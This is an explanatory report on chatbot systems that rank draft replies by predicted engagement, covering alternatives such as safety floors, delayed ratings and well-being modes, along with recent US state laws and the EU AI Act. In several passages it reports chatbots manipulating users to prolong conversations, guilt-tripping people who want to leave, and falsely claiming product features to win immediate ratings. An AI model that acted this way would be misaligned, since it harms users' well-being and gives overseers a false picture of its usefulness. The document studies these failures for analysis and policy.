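| Floors of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety | Good night |

The weighted sum ranks the good-night reply first if helpfulness has more than about 1.1 times the weight of engagement. The constraint ranks it first only if the helpfulness floor is above 0.5, because helpfulness above the floor doesn't affect the ranking. If the chatbot hadn't drafted the question, the condemnation would have ranked first on engagement alone, and the good-night reply would have ranked first under the other four rules.

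If replies are ranked by the sum of their scores, high predicted engagement can make up for poor safety. Requiring a minimum safety score prevents this. But if a chatbot writes four drafts and each has a 50% chance of passing, all four will fail about 6% of the time. The system then needs a fallback, such as drafting again or sending the most helpful draft.

The best-documented mixture is Meta's, which was used in training rather than reranking. Han and colleagues combined their heart score with scores for helpfulness and safety, but the chatbot still learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. Each score applied only to its own set of prompts, so a needless goodbye in reply to a prompt from the heart set wasn't penalized for being unhelpful. Adding up all three scores for every reply, as in the sum above, might have prevented some of the farewells. For future work, the team suggests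 counting the heart score only for replies that are already very helpful. They expect the chatbot would then say goodbye to a user who is leaving but not to one who types gibberish.

Someone also has to set the weights. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) describes a system that learns how to weight helpfulness against harmlessness for each type of user. In its test, one language model simulated the users, and another judged after five turns whether the whole conversation was satisfying. Learned weights produced more satisfying conversations than fixed ones. However, the system could learn to put less weight on harmlessness for users who are most satisfied when a chatbot encourages a harmful habit, like the simulated gamblers in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

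Floors have a different weakness, which is that ranking can favour the bad replies that the safety check misses. Suppose that 5% of drafts are manipulative, that the check catches 90% of these, and that the engagement scorer ranks the rest of them above all other drafts. The system then sends a manipulative reply 2% of the time with four drafts and 7.7% of the time with 16. A single draft sent with no check or ranking would be manipulative 5% of the time. A check that works very well on individual replies can therefore be too weak for a system that picks among many. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, which trained the chatbot itself, the chatbot learned manipulative behaviour that the judge often missed.

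### Less pressure on the score

A company can also keep its engagement score but select less strongly, most simply by comparing fewer drafts. The same kinds of reply still score highest.

Another option is to cap the engagement score, so that the system treats all drafts above a certain level as equally good. With a cap of 0.6, the question and the condemnation would tie. Breaking ties at random would send the condemnation half the time, which is worse than before. Breaking ties by helpfulness works better, because the system would send the question under a cap of 0.6 and the good night under a cap of 0.3. The system then uses the engagement score to screen out dull replies and picks the most helpful of the rest. Meta's ceiling on win rates applies a similar idea to whole models, since the team treats a very large predicted improvement as a warning.

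Developers can also monitor engagement instead of optimizing for it. A sudden fall in conversation length may mean that an update has made the chatbot incoherent, and a sudden unexplained rise may mean that it has started pleading with people to stay. Han and colleagues recommend checking the heart score before each release, to block versions that users would like less, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety.

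A company that uses such a monitor only to block the few versions that score badly selects only weakly for engagement. If it instead releases whichever of many versions brings the most people back, engagement becomes the target again. This is roughly what happened with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

### Asking users later

People can often judge a reply better after seeing its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that gave shopping advice. The chatbot could see the details of three products, such as a television's resolution, but the customer had to ask about them. One version learned from ratings given as soon as the conversation ended. The other learned from ratings that a language model gave after simulating the purchase and its outcome, including whether the product met the customer's requirement. A language model also played the customer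 during training.

The team then had 200 people shop with replies from the two versions, across ten scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product was what they needed. Buyers could then keep or return it.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Value of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
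| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The value is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claims that two televisions have 8K resolution, while the other chatbot correctly says that none of the televisions does.

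The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that surveyed its customers right after the chat would have seen no reason to prefer the honest version. Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. Raising expectations doesn't change the simulated outcome. The simulation may be wrong about what happens next, but its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading them.

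The experiment used later ratings to train the chatbots themselves, but a company could also use them to train a reranker. The morning after the quarrel, the app might ask, "Are you glad you stayed up to talk?" Later ratings help only if the user has discovered the mistake by then, as a buyer can by checking a television's resolution. A user whom the chatbot has convinced that the sister was to blame may never hear her side, and may be just as pleased with the reply a week later.

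Surveys also produce orders of magnitude less data than logs, according to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), a paper on online platforms. The paper suggests using surveys to check the engagement data. A platform can rely more on its logs if changes that raise engagement also tend to raise satisfaction in the surveys, and should rely on them less if satisfaction tends to fall.

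A large chatbot service could collect many survey answers even if it rarely got one. An app that sends 70 million replies a day and gets a survey answer for one in 10,000 of them would collect 7,000 answers a day. In 18 days it would have about 125,000, the number of examples used to train the early Chai scorer that lengthened conversations by 8.8%. A survey-based scorer might therefore work, though not very well. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't, especially if unhappy users have already left.

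Cunningham and colleagues distinguish surveys about a particular item from surveys about a user's overall experience of a platform. A reranker needs item surveys because it has to score individual replies. Overall surveys can show whether one ranking method leaves people more satisfied than another, but not which replies made the difference.

Waiting for the answers slows the process down. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) presents a partial remedy from recommender systems, where long-term satisfaction can take weeks to measure fully. Its method predicts the final result from all the data so far and updates the prediction as more arrives. In an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, it did better than methods that relied on short-term signals or waited for the full result. The method would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because a recommended item can go to many people, while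 most replies are written once for one person. The company would have to learn about kinds of reply rather than individual replies.

### Does returning mean being satisfied?

Retention, or whether users come back, covers a longer period than the next message and takes no extra effort to collect. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people have done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

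People often return to a chatbot because it is useful. An app that gives bad answers loses users, and someone who gets a good explanation of a lab result has a reason to come back with the next one. But people can also return because they have become attached to a chatbot they no longer enjoy. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by about 1.7 points out of 100 each week, while their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9. The sadder they were, the more they intended to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers estimate that if 11 people had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

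Others come back because they have nowhere else to go, like the people in Vecchione and colleagues' study who couldn't afford therapy. Most participants first used a chatbot for practical tasks and drifted into personal ones without noticing. They seldom stopped when they realised how much they relied on it.

A retention score gives the same credit whether users return because the answers are useful, because they are attached to the chatbot, or because they lack alternatives. A company could better distinguish these cases by counting a return as a success only if the user also says in a later survey that the chatbot has been good for them. This would still overrate the chatbot for users who can't tell that it is harming them, but reluctant use would no longer count as approval.

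### Written principles and well-being

A scorer can judge replies against written principles instead of predicting what users will do. A language model reads the conversation, a draft reply and the principles, and rates how well the draft meets them. This requires no engagement data, so the company can ask for qualities that users rarely reward immediately, such as disagreeing with them when they are wrong.

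Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets one such standard for its Claude models. It states that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging. We return to such friends because they add value to our lives, not out of compulsion. The document accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

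By this standard, the reply that says good night is an easy choice for the user who is going to bed. Other cases are harder because the model has to predict what a stranger would endorse on reflection. Under the constitution, it should also avoid being paternalistic or moralising. For example, a user who talks to Claude every evening may be avoiding friends or may have no friends to see.

Anthropic uses the constitution in training and has not described reranking Claude's replies by it. The company cautions that Claude's replies may not always live up to it. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, a critique from the Integrity Institute, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object that the document leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommend basing them on human rights law. Vague terms are a particular problem for ranking because, when two drafts seem about equally caring, the choice depends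 on how the judging model interprets "caring".

Anderson and colleagues argue that every language model provider should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that it optimises and evaluates for users' long-term well-being. They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeating it for weeks can stop the person from facing the truth, a harm that ratings of individual replies would not capture.

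They describe three kinds of signal that a provider could use, at increasing cost:

- Markers in a single reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty, inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, and offering support without endorsing everything the user says.
- A model that reads part of a conversation and predicts how it will turn out.
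- Direct comparisons between whole conversations, preferring those that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

The first kind applies to single replies, so a reranker could use it as soon as researchers had checked that replies with these markers leave people better off. Without that check, the markers could become another proxy, and a chatbot could learn to ask about the sister's perspective in every conversation, including with users whose sisters abuse them. The second kind could also score drafts, once there were enough known outcomes to train on.

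*Position* offers a proposal but no experiment, and it answers several objections. One is that following people up for weeks produces noisy data and invades their privacy. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and propose collecting minimal data from volunteers, but point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention without auditing the long-term effects. Another is that a well-being mode would impose someone's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues would require the chatbot to explain briefly why it disagrees, and would let users overrule it or leave the mode. A further objection is that companies could leave training alone and add features such as break reminders. The researchers reply that such features will keep conflicting with a model trained to win approval. In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders during long sessions, but its announcement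 gives no results.

### Tests of respect for users' time and autonomy

Several recent benchmarks measure how well chatbots already meet such standards. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers ten models and more than 800 desirable and undesirable behaviours. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a conversation designed to draw out a particular behaviour, and another model judges whether the chatbot showed it. The ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of cases but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%.

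The models almost always tried to prolong emotional conversations, and only 1.7% of conversations passed the test by avoiding this. Each behaviour has six scenarios for each of ten models, so that is probably one conversation out of 60. The sample is small and the simulated users put pressure on the models, so the figure doesn't show how often chatbots do this in ordinary use. It does suggest that drafts from general-purpose models often invite further conversation before any reranker chooses among them.

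*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI assistants on six behaviours related to people's control over their own lives and finds low to moderate support for that control. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. A company that ranked replies by a single autonomy score could miss such a weakness.

Building Humane Technology, which Built In describes as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, produces another test, HumaneBench. ForkLog reports that the 15 models tested behaved acceptably by default, but ten turned harmful when given a simple instruction to disregard human interests. Companies that build apps on these models write their own instructions, so a good default score doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well in a companion app.

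A company could turn such a test into a scorer by having the judging model assess whether each draft pressures the user to stay. In ImpactBench's checks, experts agreed with the judge in 80.5% of assessments and disagreed in 6.9%. When the judge assessed the same conversations three times, all three verdicts matched in 82.5% of cases. That may be reliable enough to compare models over thousands of conversations, but it is less reassuring for choosing between two similar drafts, where chance variation in the judge's verdicts may decide the result.

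Judging replies one at a time also misses harms that build up over a conversation. In one ImpactBench conversation, a model began with a balanced discussion of a job offer, but when the user pressed for an answer, it told them to turn the offer down. In another, the model first asked for a student's own ideas but ended up writing the whole essay. MIT Media Lab notes that a single reply would not have revealed either problem. A ranker would therefore need to consider the direction of the conversation as well as each candidate reply.

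### Letting users choose

Users could decide what the system selects for. Anderson and colleagues suggest three roles: a concierge that does what the user asks, a collaborator that thinks things through with the user, and a coach that challenges the user. A reranker could give each role its own weights. In the quarrel example, a user who had asked the app that afternoon for help getting to bed on time would get the reply that says good night. Someone who had asked for company in the evenings might get the one that asks a question.

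Choosing in advance lets people decide what they want before they are in the middle of a conversation they don't want to end. Social media platforms already offer controls such as "see less like this", which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate type of signal from engagement. After withdrawing its flattering update, OpenAI promised several default personalities and ways to give feedback during a conversation. Most of these options change how a chatbot talks but don't reveal what the company selects or trains its replies for. Anderson and colleagues would have providers disclose this for every mode.

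Letting users choose doesn't solve the problem if they choose what harms them, as those who preferred the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment may have done. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, engagement and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, so many users might set a "friendliness" slider where attachment is strongest. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels also influence what people choose. A setting labelled "coach" may appeal to someone who would never select one labelled "less supportive".

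Users' preferences also change, and *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models keep up with these changes over a long series of conversations. Someone who asked for blunt criticism while applying for jobs may want comfort after a bereavement, but a scorer using the old preference would still rank blunt replies higher. The app could ask from time to time whether the setting still suits the user, but frequent questions would be a nuisance. If the app guessed from recent messages instead, the system would again be deciding what the user wants.

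### Who pays?

How much a company would lose by no longer ranking replies by engagement depends partly on how it earns money. With a flat monthly subscription, each extra message uses computing power and brings in no revenue, so the company mainly needs people to renew. OpenAI similarly argues that people will subscribe for the long term if ChatGPT helps them, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Advertising gives a company more reason to want people to spend time in its product. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes advertising as a natural extension of ChatGPT, provided that ads are useful and clearly labelled, and reports record numbers of daily and weekly users. An app like Chai, which limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, also benefits from long conversations because users who reach the limit have a reason to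 pay.

No study described here measures what a chatbot company would lose by ranking for users' benefit instead. The nearest evidence is from Chai's 30-day test, which compared ranking with no ranking. By its figures, the app would have about 23% fewer new users left on day 30 if it switched off the combined scorer. Changing to a different standard would probably lose fewer users than that, because a scorer trained on helpfulness would also filter out the nonsense and repetition that drive users away.

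In the same test, the scorer that lengthened conversations most was not the one that retained the most users, which suggests that a company can keep its users without making conversations as long as possible. The difference in retention could be partly chance, though, and avoiding replies that users reject isn't the same as benefiting them.

Two other experiments suggest that users might not mind the change much. Liang and colleagues' honest shopping assistant scored only 0.05 points lower on immediate satisfaction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people came to like the colder versions more over time. But they had to talk to the chatbot every weekday, while a real user can delete a chatbot that seems cold on the first day. The first company to change may therefore lose new users to rivals that still rank for engagement, even if the users who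 stay come to like its chatbot just as much.

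## What does the law say about replies chosen for engagement?

None of the laws described here bans ranking replies by predicted engagement, although a law could protect the first company to change its ranking by requiring its rivals to change too. American states mostly prohibit particular kinds of replies to minors, and the European Union prohibits manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. A company can break these rules if its engagement ranker picks prohibited replies, and the purpose of the ranking also matters under some of them.

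### The clause California dropped

An early version of California's SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, came closest to regulating the ranker. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The clause covered adults as well as children, and the bill also required regular third-party audits.

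A live ranker trained on Chai's continuation label would probably have fallen under this clause, which names response rates. A company could have argued that asking what the sister said is ordinary conversation and doesn't "encourage" anything, but it would have had a harder time explaining why it trained a model to find the drafts most likely to get a response.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), as enacted, contains neither the clause nor the audits. It requires companies to say that a chatbot isn't human if users could be misled, to have a protocol for suicidal users, and to remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. Companies can still choose replies by predicted engagement.

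Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, in the same week that he signed SB 243 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). The vetoed bill included a clause against optimising engagement in a way that overrides a chatbot's safety guardrails. New York adopted similar wording a year later.

### Four state laws from 2026

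Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 as a new generation of rules that also cover engagement optimisation and design. California and New York passed further laws in September and October. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the laws' text, not a court ruling.

| State | Rule closest to engagement ranking | Users covered | Does a live engagement ranker fall under it? |
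|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed at minors | Probably, on a companion app |
| Oregon | Reasonable measures against rewards or affirmations meant to maximise time spent | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | Possibly, if it favours affirming replies |
| California | Reasonable measures against listed kinds of reply, such as excessive flattery | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Only through the replies it picks |
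| New York | No outputs that optimise engagement over safety guardrails | Minors, and anyone the company hasn't established is an adult | Yes, if engagement can override safety |

Washington's rule covers techniques that cause a companion chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The version that the House passed, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), gives eight examples, including excessive praise designed to prolong use, and feigned loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave. A company would have to guard against replies like "I exist solely for you, remember?", one of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

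The examples aren't exhaustive, so a court could treat the ranker itself as a technique. On an app where teenagers talk to fictional partners, a ranker trained on whether users continue the conversation prolongs emotional relationships by picking the replies it predicts will keep them talking. On a homework assistant, there may be no such relationship.

One rule in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers only "a system of rewards or affirmations", and whether it applies depends on the company's purpose. A scorer trained to predict longer conversations is good evidence that the company wants them. But compliments picked one at a time may not amount to a system, and a ranker that mostly picks questions would fall outside the rule. A separate rule covers messages that simulate distress or loneliness when a minor tries to leave, and it requires no proof of why the ranker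 chose them. Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, California's new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from producing 14 kinds of output to children. These include disproportionate flattery, discouraging breaks and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. The law has no clause on optimising engagement. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

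Two other provisions could affect a ranker more than the list of outputs. By default, a child can use a company's chatbots for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, which limits how much a ranker can gain by prolonging conversations. Companies may also use a child's personal information only as necessary for a few purposes, such as providing the service the child requested. A chatbot works without an engagement ranker, so a company would struggle to show that training one on children's conversations was necessary. The law also bans "dark patterns", designs that substantially impair a user's choices, but only in the interface for safety features and controls, not in the chatbot's replies.

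The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers many general-purpose chatbots. One of its 12 prohibited features is generating outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. The grammar is unclear, but the clause seems to apply only when a system optimises engagement and this overrides safety. If so, a company's compliance could depend on how it combines engagement and safety scores. A system that rejects every reply below a minimum safety score would probably comply, but a weighted sum, which lets high engagement make up for poor safety, would be much harder to defend.

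The other clauses prohibit replies that contain flattery, emotional appeals or unprompted questions about the user's emotions. A chatbot could probably ask "What did she say to you?" in direct response to a user who has just mentioned a quarrel. Asking the next evening whether the quarrel still hurts would probably break both the clause on unprompted questions and another that prohibits using personal matters the user disclosed more than 12 hours earlier.

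New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it, which could include an engagement scorer. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot.

An app for adults that reliably checks ages can rank replies by engagement under all four laws.

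### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Its Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans manipulation by an AI system when four conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
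- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it has the same threshold of significant harm.

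Ranking drafts by engagement does not by itself break either rule. If the ranker picks a friendly question, the first condition is not met. If it picks "I have something to tell you first" when the chatbot has nothing to tell, the reply is deceptive and may change the user's decision to leave. But a minute or two of extra conversation is not significant harm. Months of lost sleep or encouraging a gambler to keep betting might be. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, mention harm that accumulates over time and state that a company need not have intended the harm. They also state that common, lawful commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves.

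The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to a system that starts guilt-tripping users without anyone planning it. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or by gaming human feedback, without its provider intending it. A ranker that learns such techniques from users' reactions seems close to that case.

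A planned Digital Fairness Act might set a lower threshold. The Commission's 2025 consultation on the act covered dark patterns and addictive design, and the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before the act can take effect.

### What the states allege

Existing consumer protection law may apply to engagement design even if it doesn't mention it. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of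 abusing this trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. These claims concern the design as a whole, so either training on users' ratings or live reranking could support them.

The states still have to prove their claims. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to parental controls and break reminders. It called for rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

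The eight states' suits against OpenAI follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. In June, Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its app manipulates users and draws them into revealing their most private thoughts. The company had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s two months before that suit.

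A deception claim depends on a difference between what a company tells consumers and what it does, so OpenAI's public statements about what it optimises ChatGPT for could become evidence if its internal targets differed. A lawsuit also lets a state demand internal documents, such as records of how OpenAI chose the flattering GPT-4o update.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they monetise user engagement, process users' messages, generate replies and test companion chatbots for harm. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Chai did not receive an order. The Commission used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders are not accusations.

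### Proving what a ranker optimises

A user sees only one reply and can't tell which drafts the system discarded or why. An investigator can send a chatbot hundreds of goodbyes and count how often it tries to make the user feel guilty for leaving, but that count doesn't reveal what the system optimizes for when it selects replies. Chai's relatively low rate in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues illustrates this.

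Rules about a chatbot's replies are easier to enforce from outside the company than rules about the purpose behind them. A state can open accounts and check whether the chatbot feigns loneliness. But it needs the company's records to show that a system of affirmations exists to maximise the time users spend, or that engagement overrides safety.

With the right records, detecting the ranking would be easy. Suppose an app drafts four replies to each message and chooses without regard to engagement. The chance that it sends the draft with the highest engagement score ten times in a row is

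$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} \approx \text{one in a million}$$

A few dozen logged messages, with all their drafts and scores, could show whether an app usually sends the most engaging draft. A company might argue that it ranked by helpfulness and that the most helpful drafts happened to be engaging too. To check that claim, an auditor would need the scorer's training labels and the weight given to each score.

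A rule that covered only live ranking would be easy to avoid. A company could use the same engagement score to train the chatbot and then generate a single draft per message, leaving no discarded drafts to inspect. An audit would also have to cover training data, reward models and the criteria for releasing new versions.

California's SB 1119 brings back audits, but they only partly cover engagement ranking. Starting in 2029, companies must give an independent auditor all documentation reasonably necessary to check compliance. The law doesn't restrict engagement as an objective, so the auditor doesn't have to report what a ranker optimises. The public gets only a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which could leave out smaller companion apps.

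### Free speech and ordinary improvement

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that SB 243's original clause would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, courts apply strict scrutiny to rules based on the content of speech, which means the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The foundation doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what all users, especially adults, could experience. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the clause, warning that unpredictable rewards can lead to compulsive use.

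Industry groups also object that the rules are vague. In *Re*, a letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, Sepe (2026) warned that New York's bill would discourage beneficial AI for young people. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version prohibited standard, useful behaviour and would cover tutoring tools. Criticism has also come from outside business. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said it was "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a tutor's "Great question!" could be either encouragement or flattery.

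A ban on anything that increases use would also prohibit improvements such as filtering out incoherent replies. A narrower rule could allow such filtering but prohibit scoring draft replies to minors by predicted session length or further messages. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) calls for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. The narrower rule would partly meet that demand, but only someone with access to the system could test compliance.

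A rule about the scorer might also be easier to defend in court than a ban on flattery, because officials can check what a scorer was trained to predict without judging the content of replies, as they would have to do to enforce the ban. Companies could still argue that choosing a reply is protected expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' selection of posts under their own content standards as expression, but left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond solely to how users behave. A ranker that predicts only whether the user will write again resembles those feeds. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech.
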